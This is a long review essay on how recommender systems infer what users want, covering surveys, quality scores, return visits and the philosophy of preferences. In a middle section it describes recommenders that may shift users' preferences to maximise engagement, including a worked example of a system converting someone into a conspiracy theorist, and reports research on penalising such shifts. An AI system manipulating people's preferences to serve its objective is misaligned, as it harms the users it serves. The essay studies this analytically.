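Young people use social media heavily, and many have not yet formed fixed habits of following the news. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what American users aged 18 to 24 said they wanted from news with how they behaved in a mock social media feed. Many said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, considers unreliable. Participants blamed the algorithms, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality.

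The researchers then asked 20 of them to put together a feed for an invented person, partly so that they would feel less need to make themselves look good. The participants chose higher-quality posts and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement. They also tried to balance accuracy and diversity against what the invented person would find entertaining, and considered that person's social circumstances.

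These interviews can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues interviewed only people who had one. Of the 38 people who passed the earlier checks, 34 showed a gap, which hints that it is common, but this was a small group of paid survey-takers. Choosing for somebody else may also bring out a sense of duty that people don't feel when they use their own phones.

An average can also hide much wider gaps for some people. Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon interviewed six people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and proposed that personalised recommendations worsen their existing difficulties with self-regulation, harming their relationships. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of posts in a Reddit forum, found that members described struggling to start planned tasks and to stop using digital media. Tools meant to help often required the kind of effort they found hard to make,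 and they blamed themselves when the tools failed.

These studies describe how people with ADHD experience the problem, but they have no comparison group, so they can't show that the gap is wider for people with ADHD than for others. People who post about a difficulty are also likely to have it badly. If the gap is wider, it would matter for everyone's rankings, because people who struggle to stop watching add more minutes to a platform's records than people who stop easily. A system trained on total watch time would then learn most from the people whose watch time is the weakest evidence of what they want.

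### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

The Twitter audit might suggest that people would be happier with a less hostile feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several such feeds on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension changed what participants saw on their computers, using one of five ranking methods, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

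Two of the methods moved up posts that software rated highly for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down posts with insults or moral outrage. Two others replaced political posts, either with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties or with posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added stories from 95 credible news sources.

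Taken together, the new feeds reduced affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one, by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit but rose by 19 seconds on X, so X's own ranking apparently wasn't maximizing the time people spent there.

Yet people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this decline came from the feed with extra news and the feed with posts that challenged stereotypes. The feed that moved down insults and outrage reduced polarization by about as much as the feed with extra news, without significantly worsening people's experiences. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests that news about the other side may be depressing, and notes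 that the team didn't test the feeds on users before the experiment. Stray and colleagues add that the new posts may have displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow.

The effects are small, and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The researchers also chose these goals themselves, so the experiment does not test feeds built around users' stated values. But it does give a reason not to assume that people want whatever engagement ranking neglects, since a feed can be better for political life and a little less pleasant to read.

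### Where the gap is wide and where it is narrow

How much people regret looking at something seems to depend a great deal on how they came to see it. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret* (2024) used an AI model to classify about 34,000 smartphone screenshots by activity, and asked participants how much they regretted each session. They most regretted looking at recommended posts and comment threads. They regretted looking at posts from accounts they subscribed to somewhat less, and messaging and searching less again. This suggests that the time Nora spends on her sister's clips is a fairly good sign of what she values, and a much better one than the time she spends on the arguments her app plays next.

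*SwitchTube* (2026) reports a similar result from a test of alternative YouTube interfaces. Participants rated the version built around recommendations lower than a version designed for people who arrive with something specific in mind. One participant spent more time in the second version but still thought the time was better spent, so spending longer doesn't necessarily mean having a worse experience.

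Watch time is an especially poor measure of what people want in *Compass* (2026), a ten-day study of 15 people's video feeds. In the ordinary version of the feed, the videos people wanted to see made up 20.3 per cent of the content and received 21.0 per cent of the watch time. With so few participants this is only suggestive, but it would mean that watch time gave the platform almost no information about which videos people wanted to see.

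The gap is therefore probably narrow for searches, messages, likes, reposts and the decision to follow an account, all of which involve some intention. It looks wider for political posts, replies, comment threads and whatever a platform plays next. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and from feeds of posts and videos, and much less of it is about shopping.

All of these findings except the ones about limits and rentals depend on accurate self-reports, and there are signs that people often can't give them. When Epstein and colleagues asked participants which values they thought X's algorithm promoted, both Democrats and Republicans overestimated how well it matched their own values. If people misjudge a feed they look at every day, they may also misjudge what a different one would do for them.

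Stated preferences also depend on the question. The same person can give different scores for what they "actually" want to read and what they "ideally" want to read. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people who looked back over two weeks reported slightly worse experiences, but the single questions that appeared in their feeds each week showed no significant difference. The effect may have been too small to detect with one question, but a platform that relied on the weekly question would have concluded that nothing had changed.

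Even an honest and well-informed survey answer can leave out how much something matters to a person. Nora might say yes to both a clip from her sister and a funny clip from a stranger, and the survey would record the same answer for each. She might not notice if the stranger's clip disappeared, but if the app stopped showing her sister's clips, the two of them might talk less, and the platform couldn't have predicted that from her answers.

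## Should reflective judgment count for more than impulse?

A gap between what people watch and what they say they want is a problem only if what they say deserves more weight. This was an assumption of the two-selves model, in which only the reflective self's benefit counted as real. Suppose a viewer, Tom, tells a streaming service that he wants documentaries but watches comedies most evenings. He may have said "documentaries" because it sounds better, and the comedies may be doing him good, so following his stated preference, as a critic of engagement would recommend, might not serve him better.

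### Desires about desires

The best-known philosophical support for the reflective self comes from Harry Frankfurt's work on free will. Brown took from it the idea of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Sider's teaching handout *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines two more terms. A person's will is the desire that leads them to act, and a second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will. On most evenings, Tom's will is the desire for a comedy. If he wants his interest in documentaries to determine what he watches instead, he has a second-order volition that he fails to act on.

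Tom could also have the second-order desire without the volition. He might like the idea of craving long films about canals but not want to sit through one. He could naturally answer "documentaries" in a survey whether or not he had the volition.

*Frankfurt's Theory*, a university course page, explains that Frankfurt used the word "wanton" for someone with no second-order volitions, who doesn't care which desires move him. He contrasted the wanton with an unwilling addict, who takes a drug while wishing that his desire for it didn't move him. Tom might resemble either of them, and his viewing record would be the same. He has a reflective preference for the service to respect if he presses play every night and wishes he hadn't, but not if he watches comedies without ever giving the matter a thought.

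Frankfurt's account explains why the addict's failure feels like a defeat, but not why the losing desire was wiser. A second-order desire is still a desire, and Tom may have picked his up from colleagues who discuss documentaries over lunch. Appealing to a third-order desire that endorses it would raise the same question.

Brown partly answers this by also requiring self-understanding. In Brown's account, people are authentic to the extent that they act on desires they endorse and understand what those desires are. Brown's example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wants, deep down, to paint. She first has to realise whose ambition she has been following. By the same reasoning, if Tom finds documentaries dull and is only trying to impress his colleagues, watching more of them would make him less authentic. Brown's account can therefore account for vanity, but it makes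 the service's job harder because the service has only Tom's answer to go on.

These accounts don't favour serious material either. Tom may endorse his comedies on reflection, as Nora might endorse her car-park arguments. People who defend light entertainment against critics of engagement are often objecting to ranking films by worthiness, and a defender of reflective judgment can agree with them.

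Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires by design, because viewing records are so ambiguous. This is a fair criticism of the signals that dominate most rankings, but some behaviour does express second-order desires. Tom might save documentaries to a list, or set a limit on his evening viewing, as many participants did in the *Digital Addiction* experiment. A service that ignored these actions would neglect evidence it already had.

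### What people learn from their recommendations

Recommenders can also help people find out what they want. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who defer to an algorithm about their own minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House did not defer to the algorithm, because she herself answered the question that her recommendations had raised.

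Recommendations can help people understand themselves only if people interpret them correctly. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and sees less of her relatives. But she may be getting the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Similarly, a home page full of comedies might help Tom admit that he likes them, but it would mislead him if they were there because his daughter uses his account. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain what the users they treat as similar have in common.

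Brown also sees a risk in giving users more control. House would probably never have asked for the playlist that made her think. If the service showed Tom only the documentaries he had requested, he might not discover that he no longer liked them.

### Cleaning up choices

Economists and philosophers have looked for ways to identify what people want without taking either their words or their behaviour at face value. One is to ask what someone would prefer with all the relevant facts, which gives an "informed" preference. Another is to correct for biases, which gives a "laundered" one. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to stay closer to actual choices. They describe each choice by the options available and an "ancillary condition", which is a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an outside planner treats as irrelevant to its value. Examples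 include the time of choosing and which option is the default. Their rule is roughly

x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available

Suppose Tom can plan his viewing in advance.

| When he chooses for Wednesday evening | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| On Sunday | Documentary, comedy, shopping channel | Documentary |
| On Wednesday evening | Documentary, comedy, shopping channel | Comedy |

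Tom never chooses the shopping channel when he could have either film, so the rule ranks both films above it. It does not rank the films against each other, because he has chosen each over the other. Bernheim and Rangel would rather accept this ambiguity than overrule one of his choices without good reason.

Bernheim and Rangel allow some choices to be set aside, mainly when people misperceive their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. This isn't evidence that they want to be run over. Bernheim and Rangel treat addiction similarly. They cite evidence that repeated drug use disrupts how the brain forecasts rewards whenever the user encounters cues associated with the drug. They therefore rely on choices made away from those cues, such as commitments made in advance.

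Tom's Wednesday choice might be suspect for the same reason if the comedy started automatically and he forgot that he had saved a documentary. But if he is merely tired and knows what both films are like, he hasn't misperceived anything. One could argue that Sunday's choice is the better guide because he made it away from temptation, or that Wednesday's is better because people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel describe both positions and conclude that choices alone cannot decide between them.

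Asking Tom which of his choices should count would not settle it either. Any answer he gives before Wednesday is also a choice made in advance, so it can't be impartial evidence that choices made in advance are better. The service could ask him whether to trust that answer, but the same problem would come up again. Counting his choices doesn't help either. If Tom planned Wednesday's film on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, he might choose the documentary three times and the comedy once. But if he rarely plans ahead, he makes most of his choices on the sofa.

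### Who decides what counts as a distortion?

Edelman and colleagues object that every method of cleaning up preferences depends on judgments from outside the theory. Someone has to decide how much information counts as "full" and which conditions are ancillary, and that requires a view about what is good for people. They add that these methods can only exclude distorted choices and can't identify what the person cares about. This is one of their reasons for preferring thick models of value.

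The objection is much stronger in some cases than in others. Almost everyone would agree that the pedestrian who looks the wrong way is making a mistake. Even Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), who oppose the whole approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that a household has probably made a mistake if it pays more than it needs to for identical energy. They point out that tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and they see no equivalent ranking for choices such as an apple or a chocolate bar.

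On Sunday, Tom planned to watch a different film on Wednesday, but by then he was tired and chose a comedy. We can call his tiredness a distortion only if we think he ought to spend his evenings on something better than unwinding. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to a person's welfare, not as an ancillary condition, because food is worth more to someone who is hungry. Tiredness seems similar. A comedy may be the better film for Tom when he is tired, and his mistake may have been forgetting on Sunday how he would feel by Wednesday.

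Choosing in advance doesn't guarantee a neutral point of view. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy one than those who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. Tom's plans may likewise depend on whether he makes them after an inspiring lecture or a bad night's sleep.

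This weakens the case for automatically giving planned choices priority, but some can still deserve it. If Tom chooses documentaries for the following week in many different moods, and is usually glad afterwards when he watches one, the service has good reason to trust those choices. It has much less reason to do so if he chooses documentaries only on Sundays and abandons each after ten minutes.

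### Is there a rational self underneath?

Infante and colleagues deny that people have a complete set of true preferences for economists to recover. They argue that attempts to "purify" preferences treat each person as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell. They criticize, among others, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who call a decision bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

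To test this idea, they imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria, whichever is more prominent on the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. He knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake, and could resist either if he decided that he should. But the facts may not determine how much pleasure is worth how much health. If he can't settle the question by reasoning, he makes no error by taking whatever is at the front. Similarly, Tom might know everything about every film in the catalogue and still not rank comedies above documentaries or the reverse. It would then be reasonable for him to watch whichever the service put at the top.

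This is a good argument against assuming that everyone has a full hidden ranking of films, but people may still sometimes have a considered preference that they fail to act on. Infante and colleagues allow that a model with two competing systems is perhaps reasonable for drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Their objection is therefore weakest for people who keep trying to use an app less and can't, and the complaint about engagement is strongest for those same people.

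*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification against the charge that it needs an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality (how well a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). The service would then look for the pattern of viewing that best fits Tom's other attitudes, without the odd assumption that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside him. However, several patterns might fit equally well. Infante and colleagues had counted Hausman among the supporters of purification, but in a reply, *On the Econ within*, they acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

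Infante and colleagues suggest that economists could respect people's choices without asking what preferences lie behind them, for instance by judging policies on the opportunities they give people. For Tom, this would mean keeping both kinds of film easy to find. The idea is attractive, but a recommender still has to list something first. Thaler and Sunstein make the same point about a cafeteria director, who has to arrange the food in some order. If Tom tends to watch whatever is at the top, any order will influence what he chooses.

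The remaining worry is paternalism. Infante and colleagues compare purification with the more open paternalism of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child does want the chocolate and would enjoy it, so the parent is overriding a desire, not correcting a mistake. A service that hid comedies from Tom because its staff considered them trivial would be treating him like that child. If he had switched on a setting that favoured documentaries on weekdays, and could switch it off, the service would be following his instructions.

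It is harder to judge a service that infers, without being asked, that Tom would like fewer comedies. Hausman and Welch, whose work Infante and colleagues discuss, contrast rational persuasion with "shaping" choices by exploiting flaws in people's decision-making. They argue that shaping reduces people's control over their own evaluations, even when it is for their benefit. By this standard, the service could reasonably remind Tom that he saved a documentary on Sunday, but it should not rank the comedies lower without telling him. The same standard applies to an engagement ranking. If it ranks the documentary lower because Tom can't resist what autoplay offers him, it also shapes his choice, and does so without aiming to benefit him.

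### When the recommender changes the preference

So far we have assumed that Tom's preferences are fixed. But suppose he loved documentaries when he joined, and a year of recommendations has given him a taste for comedies that he now endorses. Asking him to reflect would no longer reveal a conflict between his impulses and his judgment.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a system designed to maximise clicks will change its users' preferences to make them more predictable. In a forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) called this a bold claim and asked for evidence. The X experiment described earlier showed that a feed can change people's political views and whom they follow, but not that the system had learned to change people because doing so served its objective. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including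 Russell, acknowledge in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

Under one proposal, a platform would estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before launching it. The platform first trains a model on records of what it showed people and what they chose. The model infers each person's current preferences, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The platform then simulates the new recommender by repeatedly generating a list of items, predicting the person's choice and adding that choice to the person's history. This gives a forecast of how the person's preferences will change.

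The forecast does not show whether a change is bad, so Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", a range of preferences that they trust not to be particularly harmful. They use two reference points. One is the person's initial preferences, and the other is the preferences the person would develop with a recommender that picked items at random, which they call "natural" shifts. Their recommender tries to maximise

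value under current preferences + value under initial preferences + value under random-feed preferences

Suppose Tom has been watching comedies for months, and the model scores another comedy 9, 4 and 5 for him on these three measures, a total of 18. A documentary scores 6, 7 and 6, a total of 19. The system would recommend the documentary, although Tom would currently enjoy the comedy more.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table gives the average totals over each user's sequence of choices.

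| What the recommender maximises | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with the next item | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three measures over the long run | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-run engagement scored best on users' current preferences, partly because it had changed them. Its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The recommender that maximised all three measures stayed much closer to the trusted range, but its engagement was about 30 per cent lower. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction "slight", but a company might disagree. The method also worked when they trained the recommender only on a model learned from past records, as a real platform would have to.

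These results show that the method can work, but they don't establish that it would work on real people. The researchers deliberately built a setting that rewarded manipulation, and real preferences are probably more complicated. They also caution that what they call preferences explain momentary behaviour but don't capture long-term preferences. If Tom already watched comedies when he joined, the method would preserve that taste without accounting for his ambition to watch documentaries.

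The trusted range also depends on contestable choices. Using initial preferences alone would penalise Tom for developing any new interest. For natural shifts, Carroll and colleagues would ideally have asked how people's tastes would develop if they knew about all the available content and fully controlled the process, but this is a form of informed preference and has the same difficulties. The random feed they used instead isn't neutral either, because random picks from a catalogue of mostly comedies would mostly be comedies.

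In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight standards for judging a system that can change people's preferences and found a problem with each.

| Which preferences judge the system | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | It can pay to change people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
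| Those the person starts with | People can get stuck with them, or be led into something they come to hate |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people to do better than that |
| Those at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | There may be almost nothing the system can do |
| Those at this moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait can still pay |
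| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| All of them, with no version of the person worse off than without the system | The system may again have to do nothing |

A person can reflect well and still not know what something will be like, which is a reason to let later experience count against an earlier ideal. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant faithful to his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him while he was miserable, even though the ambition may have been sincere and carefully considered.

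But later experience can't be decisive either. In another of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing them to him subtracts 100 points the first time and adds 100 each time after that, so a system scored by his preferences at each moment will convert him if it has at least three rounds. The same numbers could describe someone who doesn't want documentaries until he has watched one, but many people would call that change an education. Carroll and colleagues likewise observe that a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. The difference must therefore come from something the numbers leave out, such as whether the new belief is true or whether the system deceived the person.

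A service can sometimes avoid choosing between the different versions of a person. A top row with both comedies and documentaries would probably suit Tom better than an unsorted catalogue, whichever taste he ends up with, so it could meet even the strict standard in the last row of the table. But Bob's two sets of preferences are so opposed that the only policy acceptable under both is to leave him alone.

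## How far do surveys, quality scores and return visits repair the measure?

Platforms have to rank items even though nobody has settled which of a person's preferences should count. Most improvements they have tried still sort items by a number, but base it on something better than clicks and watch time. Platforms ask people about particular items, score the items for quality, or check whether people come back.

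### Asking about single items

An item survey asks about one post or video, for example "Is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. Platforms usually show them to a random sample of users, so a small group of very active users affects the answers less than it affects clicks and comments.

As at YouTube, the platform has to predict how people who don't reply would have answered. It uses the answers it has to train a model that predicts a viewer's answer from what it knows about the viewer, the item and what the viewer did. It can then run the model on every candidate item for every user, including people who have never seen a survey. The predicted answer becomes another term in the scoring formula, with its own weight, just like a predicted like.

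These predictions of survey answers are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, the model would correctly pick the higher of two random answers about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But a feed makes many choices, so small advantages add up. The tenth of items with the highest predictions would score about 0.35 standard deviations above average on people's actual answers. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better on some subjects than others, for instance better on cats than on politics.

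Survey answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants had often seen significant differences between answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" People rarely choose anything below 4 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" is such an easy standard to meet that it hardly separates good posts from very good ones. YouTube once addressed this by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

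Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can exploit this sensitivity by trying out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may well be right, but if the claim is true, the company was mostly using users' answers to justify a decision it had already made.

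### What survey-based ranking achieved in 2026

In 2024, several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. Some has since come from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", which appears once someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video. The app shows the question on about 0.5 per cent of views and gets a response on fewer than 2 per cent of those, which is less than one answer for every 10,000 views.

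Answers this rare would have almost no influence if a single model learned from them and from watch time together. Li and colleagues therefore give the answers their own small set of parameters, which learns only from them. The main model, which learns from behaviour, can use these parameters but can't change them. A further training step takes pairs of videos in which one received a better answer than the other, and trains the main model to rank that video higher.

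The researchers tested the system for seven days in two parts of the app. Retention rose by 0.042 and 0.043 per cent, watch time rose by 0.563 and 0.456 per cent, and "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.652 and 1.129 per cent. *SWIM* (2026) reports that a change to Kuaishou's re-ranking stage, made without using surveys, raised seven-day retention by 0.048 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.09). The survey-based system therefore raised retention about as much as an ordinary engineering improvement. The fall in dissatisfied answers is better evidence that it helped users, although it comes from the same question the system was trained on.

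Li and colleagues checked their survey against behaviour and found that people who said they were satisfied with a video had also engaged with it more than they usually did. This reverses the reasoning of the 1990s, when researchers trusted reading time because it agreed with ratings. Some agreement is reassuring, since a survey unrelated to behaviour would be suspicious. But the survey is most useful where it disagrees with behaviour, and this check can't show which is right in those cases.

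Other recent tests have a similar difficulty. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) corrects Li and colleagues' system for bias in the satisfaction labels. A seven-day test found further gains, but it counted watch time, likes and comments as measures of satisfaction. *SaFRO* (2026) reports a longer test, in which 10 per cent of Kuaishou's search traffic used a ranking designed for satisfaction. The ranking's retention advantage over an engagement-based one kept growing over 60 days, and people rephrased their searches less often. The drop in rephrasing is useful evidence because the bug at Bing had raised usage by making people search again.

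Surveys can show a platform how often it misjudges what interests people. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asked viewers of Reels, its short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?" and weighted the answers to correct for who saw the survey and who responded. Meta's earlier rules for detecting interests had a precision of 48.3 per cent, meaning that viewers agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, though it could still be much better than chance if few videos match people's interests.

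### Quality scores and the two reversals

A quality score rates an item without regard to who is looking at it. The score may come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their ratings, or a simple rule. Facebook, for example, has used "click gap", which is based on how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere. Many people at the workshop said that higher-quality items tended to have lower predicted engagement on their platforms, especially in politics and health. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

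Ranking by quality can reduce engagement at first. Three weeks after YouTube began to rank videos lower if it considered them trashy or sensational, people were watching 0.5 per cent less. By three months, watch time had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group.

Facebook ran the opposite experiment by removing many quality terms from the rankings of a random group of users. The most important of these were penalties for clickbait and "ad farms". After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years it was less active than other users.

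Together, these cases are the best evidence that some content raises engagement for a while and then drives people away. A test of the usual one or two weeks would probably have led both companies to the wrong decision. The two-selves model offers one explanation, which is that users leave once visits stop being worth their time but may take months to notice. But the only public sources for these results are an executive's account, leaked documents and a journalist's book, none of which gives the size of either long-run effect. Platforms may also have run similar tests in which activity never recovered.

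The reversals show that users were more active, not that they were better off. Platforms also have reasons besides retention to care about quality, because advertisers, regulators and app stores care about it. A quality score that is the same for everyone can't distinguish someone who enjoys celebrity gossip with friends from someone who can't stop reading it alone at night.

Platforms can avoid some judgments about taste by looking at who engages with an item as well as how many people do. A 2020 Facebook study of comments found that content was of much higher quality when the people engaging with it were politically mixed than when they were politically alike. But people on opposite political sides can easily like the same clickbait, so this method is probably more useful for political posts than for entertainment.

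### Treating value as a hidden variable

Even with surveys and quality scores, a platform must still decide how many points each action deserves. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, propose estimating this from data with a method psychologists use to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. In their model, a user either values an item or doesn't. Nobody observes this, but it affects whether the user clicks, replies or lingers. The platform ranks items by the probability that the user values them, given everything the user did.

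To connect this hidden variable to the world, the method needs one action whose meaning the designers are willing to assume, which they call an anchor. Twitter had a "See less often" button on its notifications, and Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the notification. In the simplest version of the model, which assumes that people value half of all notifications and that actions are otherwise unrelated, the arithmetic is short:

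chance the user values it, given an action = 1 − 0.5 × (rate of the action on notifications marked "See less often") ÷ (rate of the action on all notifications)

Here are some invented figures:

| Action | Rate on marked notifications | Rate on all notifications | Chance the user values it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retweet | 0.1% | 2% | 0.975 |
| Watch the video | 6% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Click | 30% | 20% | 0.25 |

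People hardly ever retweet something and then ask to see less of it, so a retweet is strong evidence of value. The figure for clicks is misleading because people often click on a notification to find out what it is before they reject it. This makes clicks common among rejected notifications, so they look like evidence against value. If people clicked on more than 40 per cent of the notifications they rejected, the formula would give a negative probability.

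Milli and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted their model to three days of notification data from millions of Twitter users. The simplest version gave mostly negative probabilities, which they set to zero. A second version allowed for actions that require an earlier one, as replying to a tweet requires opening it. The full version also allowed for people clicking or opening a notification before deciding to press "See less often".

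| Action | Simplest version | With required steps | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watch the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Follow a link | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Linger for more than 12 seconds | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |

The full version can also combine actions in ways a weighted sum can't. For example, spending a long time in the app is good evidence of value if the notification brought the person there (0.91), but not if the person was already using the app (0.64).

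These figures depend heavily on assumptions. Milli and colleagues estimated how often people click on things they value by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that people valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They acknowledge that if the algorithm had been built to attract clicks, its notifications would get more clicks for reasons other than value. The model would then wrongly attribute some of those extra clicks to value.

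The model gives a reply a 93 per cent chance of indicating value, which looks too high. In the 2024 audit of X, people's replies bore almost no relation to their values, though the two studies measured different things, and the audit looked at a feed rather than notifications. Someone who enjoys arguing may never press "See less often", and the model would then count their angry replies as signs of value. The model also gives a pause of more than twelve seconds a very high probability of indicating value, but Brown found six explanations for such pauses. Pausing on a tweet one has opened is more deliberate than pausing while scrolling, but people also stay to read things that annoy them.

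Milli and colleagues list five kinds of evidence for a good measure: whether the available actions cover what people value, whether people act for the reasons the designers suppose, whether the results fit together sensibly, whether they agree with outside evidence such as surveys, and whether using the measure has good consequences. They acknowledge that they tested only whether the results fit together. That test is fairly weak, because they added the last links to the model after earlier versions gave implausible results.

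The method's main advantage is that it requires designers to state their assumptions, which a list of weights doesn't. It also makes good use of rare signals. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. But when it used feedback such as closing a post to predict what people would dislike, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3 per cent.

### Inferring benefit from return visits

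Cunningham argues in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that platforms rank by engagement largely because it improves retention. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a way to use return visits directly to work out which content did people good. The title refers to a psychological theory that contrasts fast, impulsive decisions (System 1) with slow, deliberate ones (System 2).

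They assume that a visit can bring someone back in two ways. Compulsive content creates a strong pull that fades quickly, and useful content creates a weaker one that lasts. Each past visit therefore adds two terms to the rate at which a person opens the app:

added visits per day = α₁ × β₁ × e^(−β₁ × days since) + α₂ × β₂ × e^(−β₂ × days since)

α₁ is the number of further visits that the impulsive pull eventually produces, and α₂ is the number that the benefit produces. β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which the two effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues mostly use 4 and 1 in their simulations. Suppose one visit is mainly compulsive, with α₁ at 0.4 and α₂ at 0.1, and another is mainly useful, with these reversed.

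| Time since the visit | Added by the compulsive visit | Added by the useful visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| 1 day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The compulsive visit and the useful visit each lead to half a further visit on average, so a count of return visits would treat them as equal. But the compulsive visit has its effect almost at once, and after about eleven hours the useful one is more likely to prompt a return. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a platform can separate the two effects if it has enough data on when someone visits and what they saw. It can then recommend items based only on their benefit to the user.

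Agarwal and colleagues tested this only on simulated users. When compulsive and useful content differed even moderately, ranking by both together gave the user little more than half the benefit of ranking by estimated usefulness. One experiment used about a million visits by a single simulated user, which would take a real person 280 years at ten visits a day. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar people. The proof also assumes that what someone sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real feeds adapt to each visit.

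A bigger problem is that habit also brings people back. The method counts any lasting pull as benefit, and habits can last for years. The *Digital Addiction* experiment suggested that people use social media partly out of habit. When Agarwal and colleagues made the impulsive pull fade as slowly as the useful one, their method could no longer separate the two. They explicitly leave out long-term addiction. People who stay on Instagram because all their friends are there would also appear to benefit.

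Return visits can also understate value, since a good video on fixing a tap may mean that the viewer doesn't need another one for years. They are therefore better evidence for services that offer continuing pleasures, such as music, than for services that solve a problem once. Agarwal and colleagues also warn against simply maximising the number of daily users, since a platform could do that by making each session compulsive enough to bring people back before the effect wears off.

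One way to reduce these problems is to look at what people return to. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a two-month test at Pinterest, where users save images called Pins. The test had about 12 million users in each group, and the company ranked some users' recommendations partly by how likely they were to save a Pin and come back to it. Clicks on previously saved Pins rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent. Someone who saves a recipe and opens it again a week later has chosen it twice, so they are less likely to be acting on a passing impulse. The test doesn't show whether people cooked the recipes they reopened or were glad they had.

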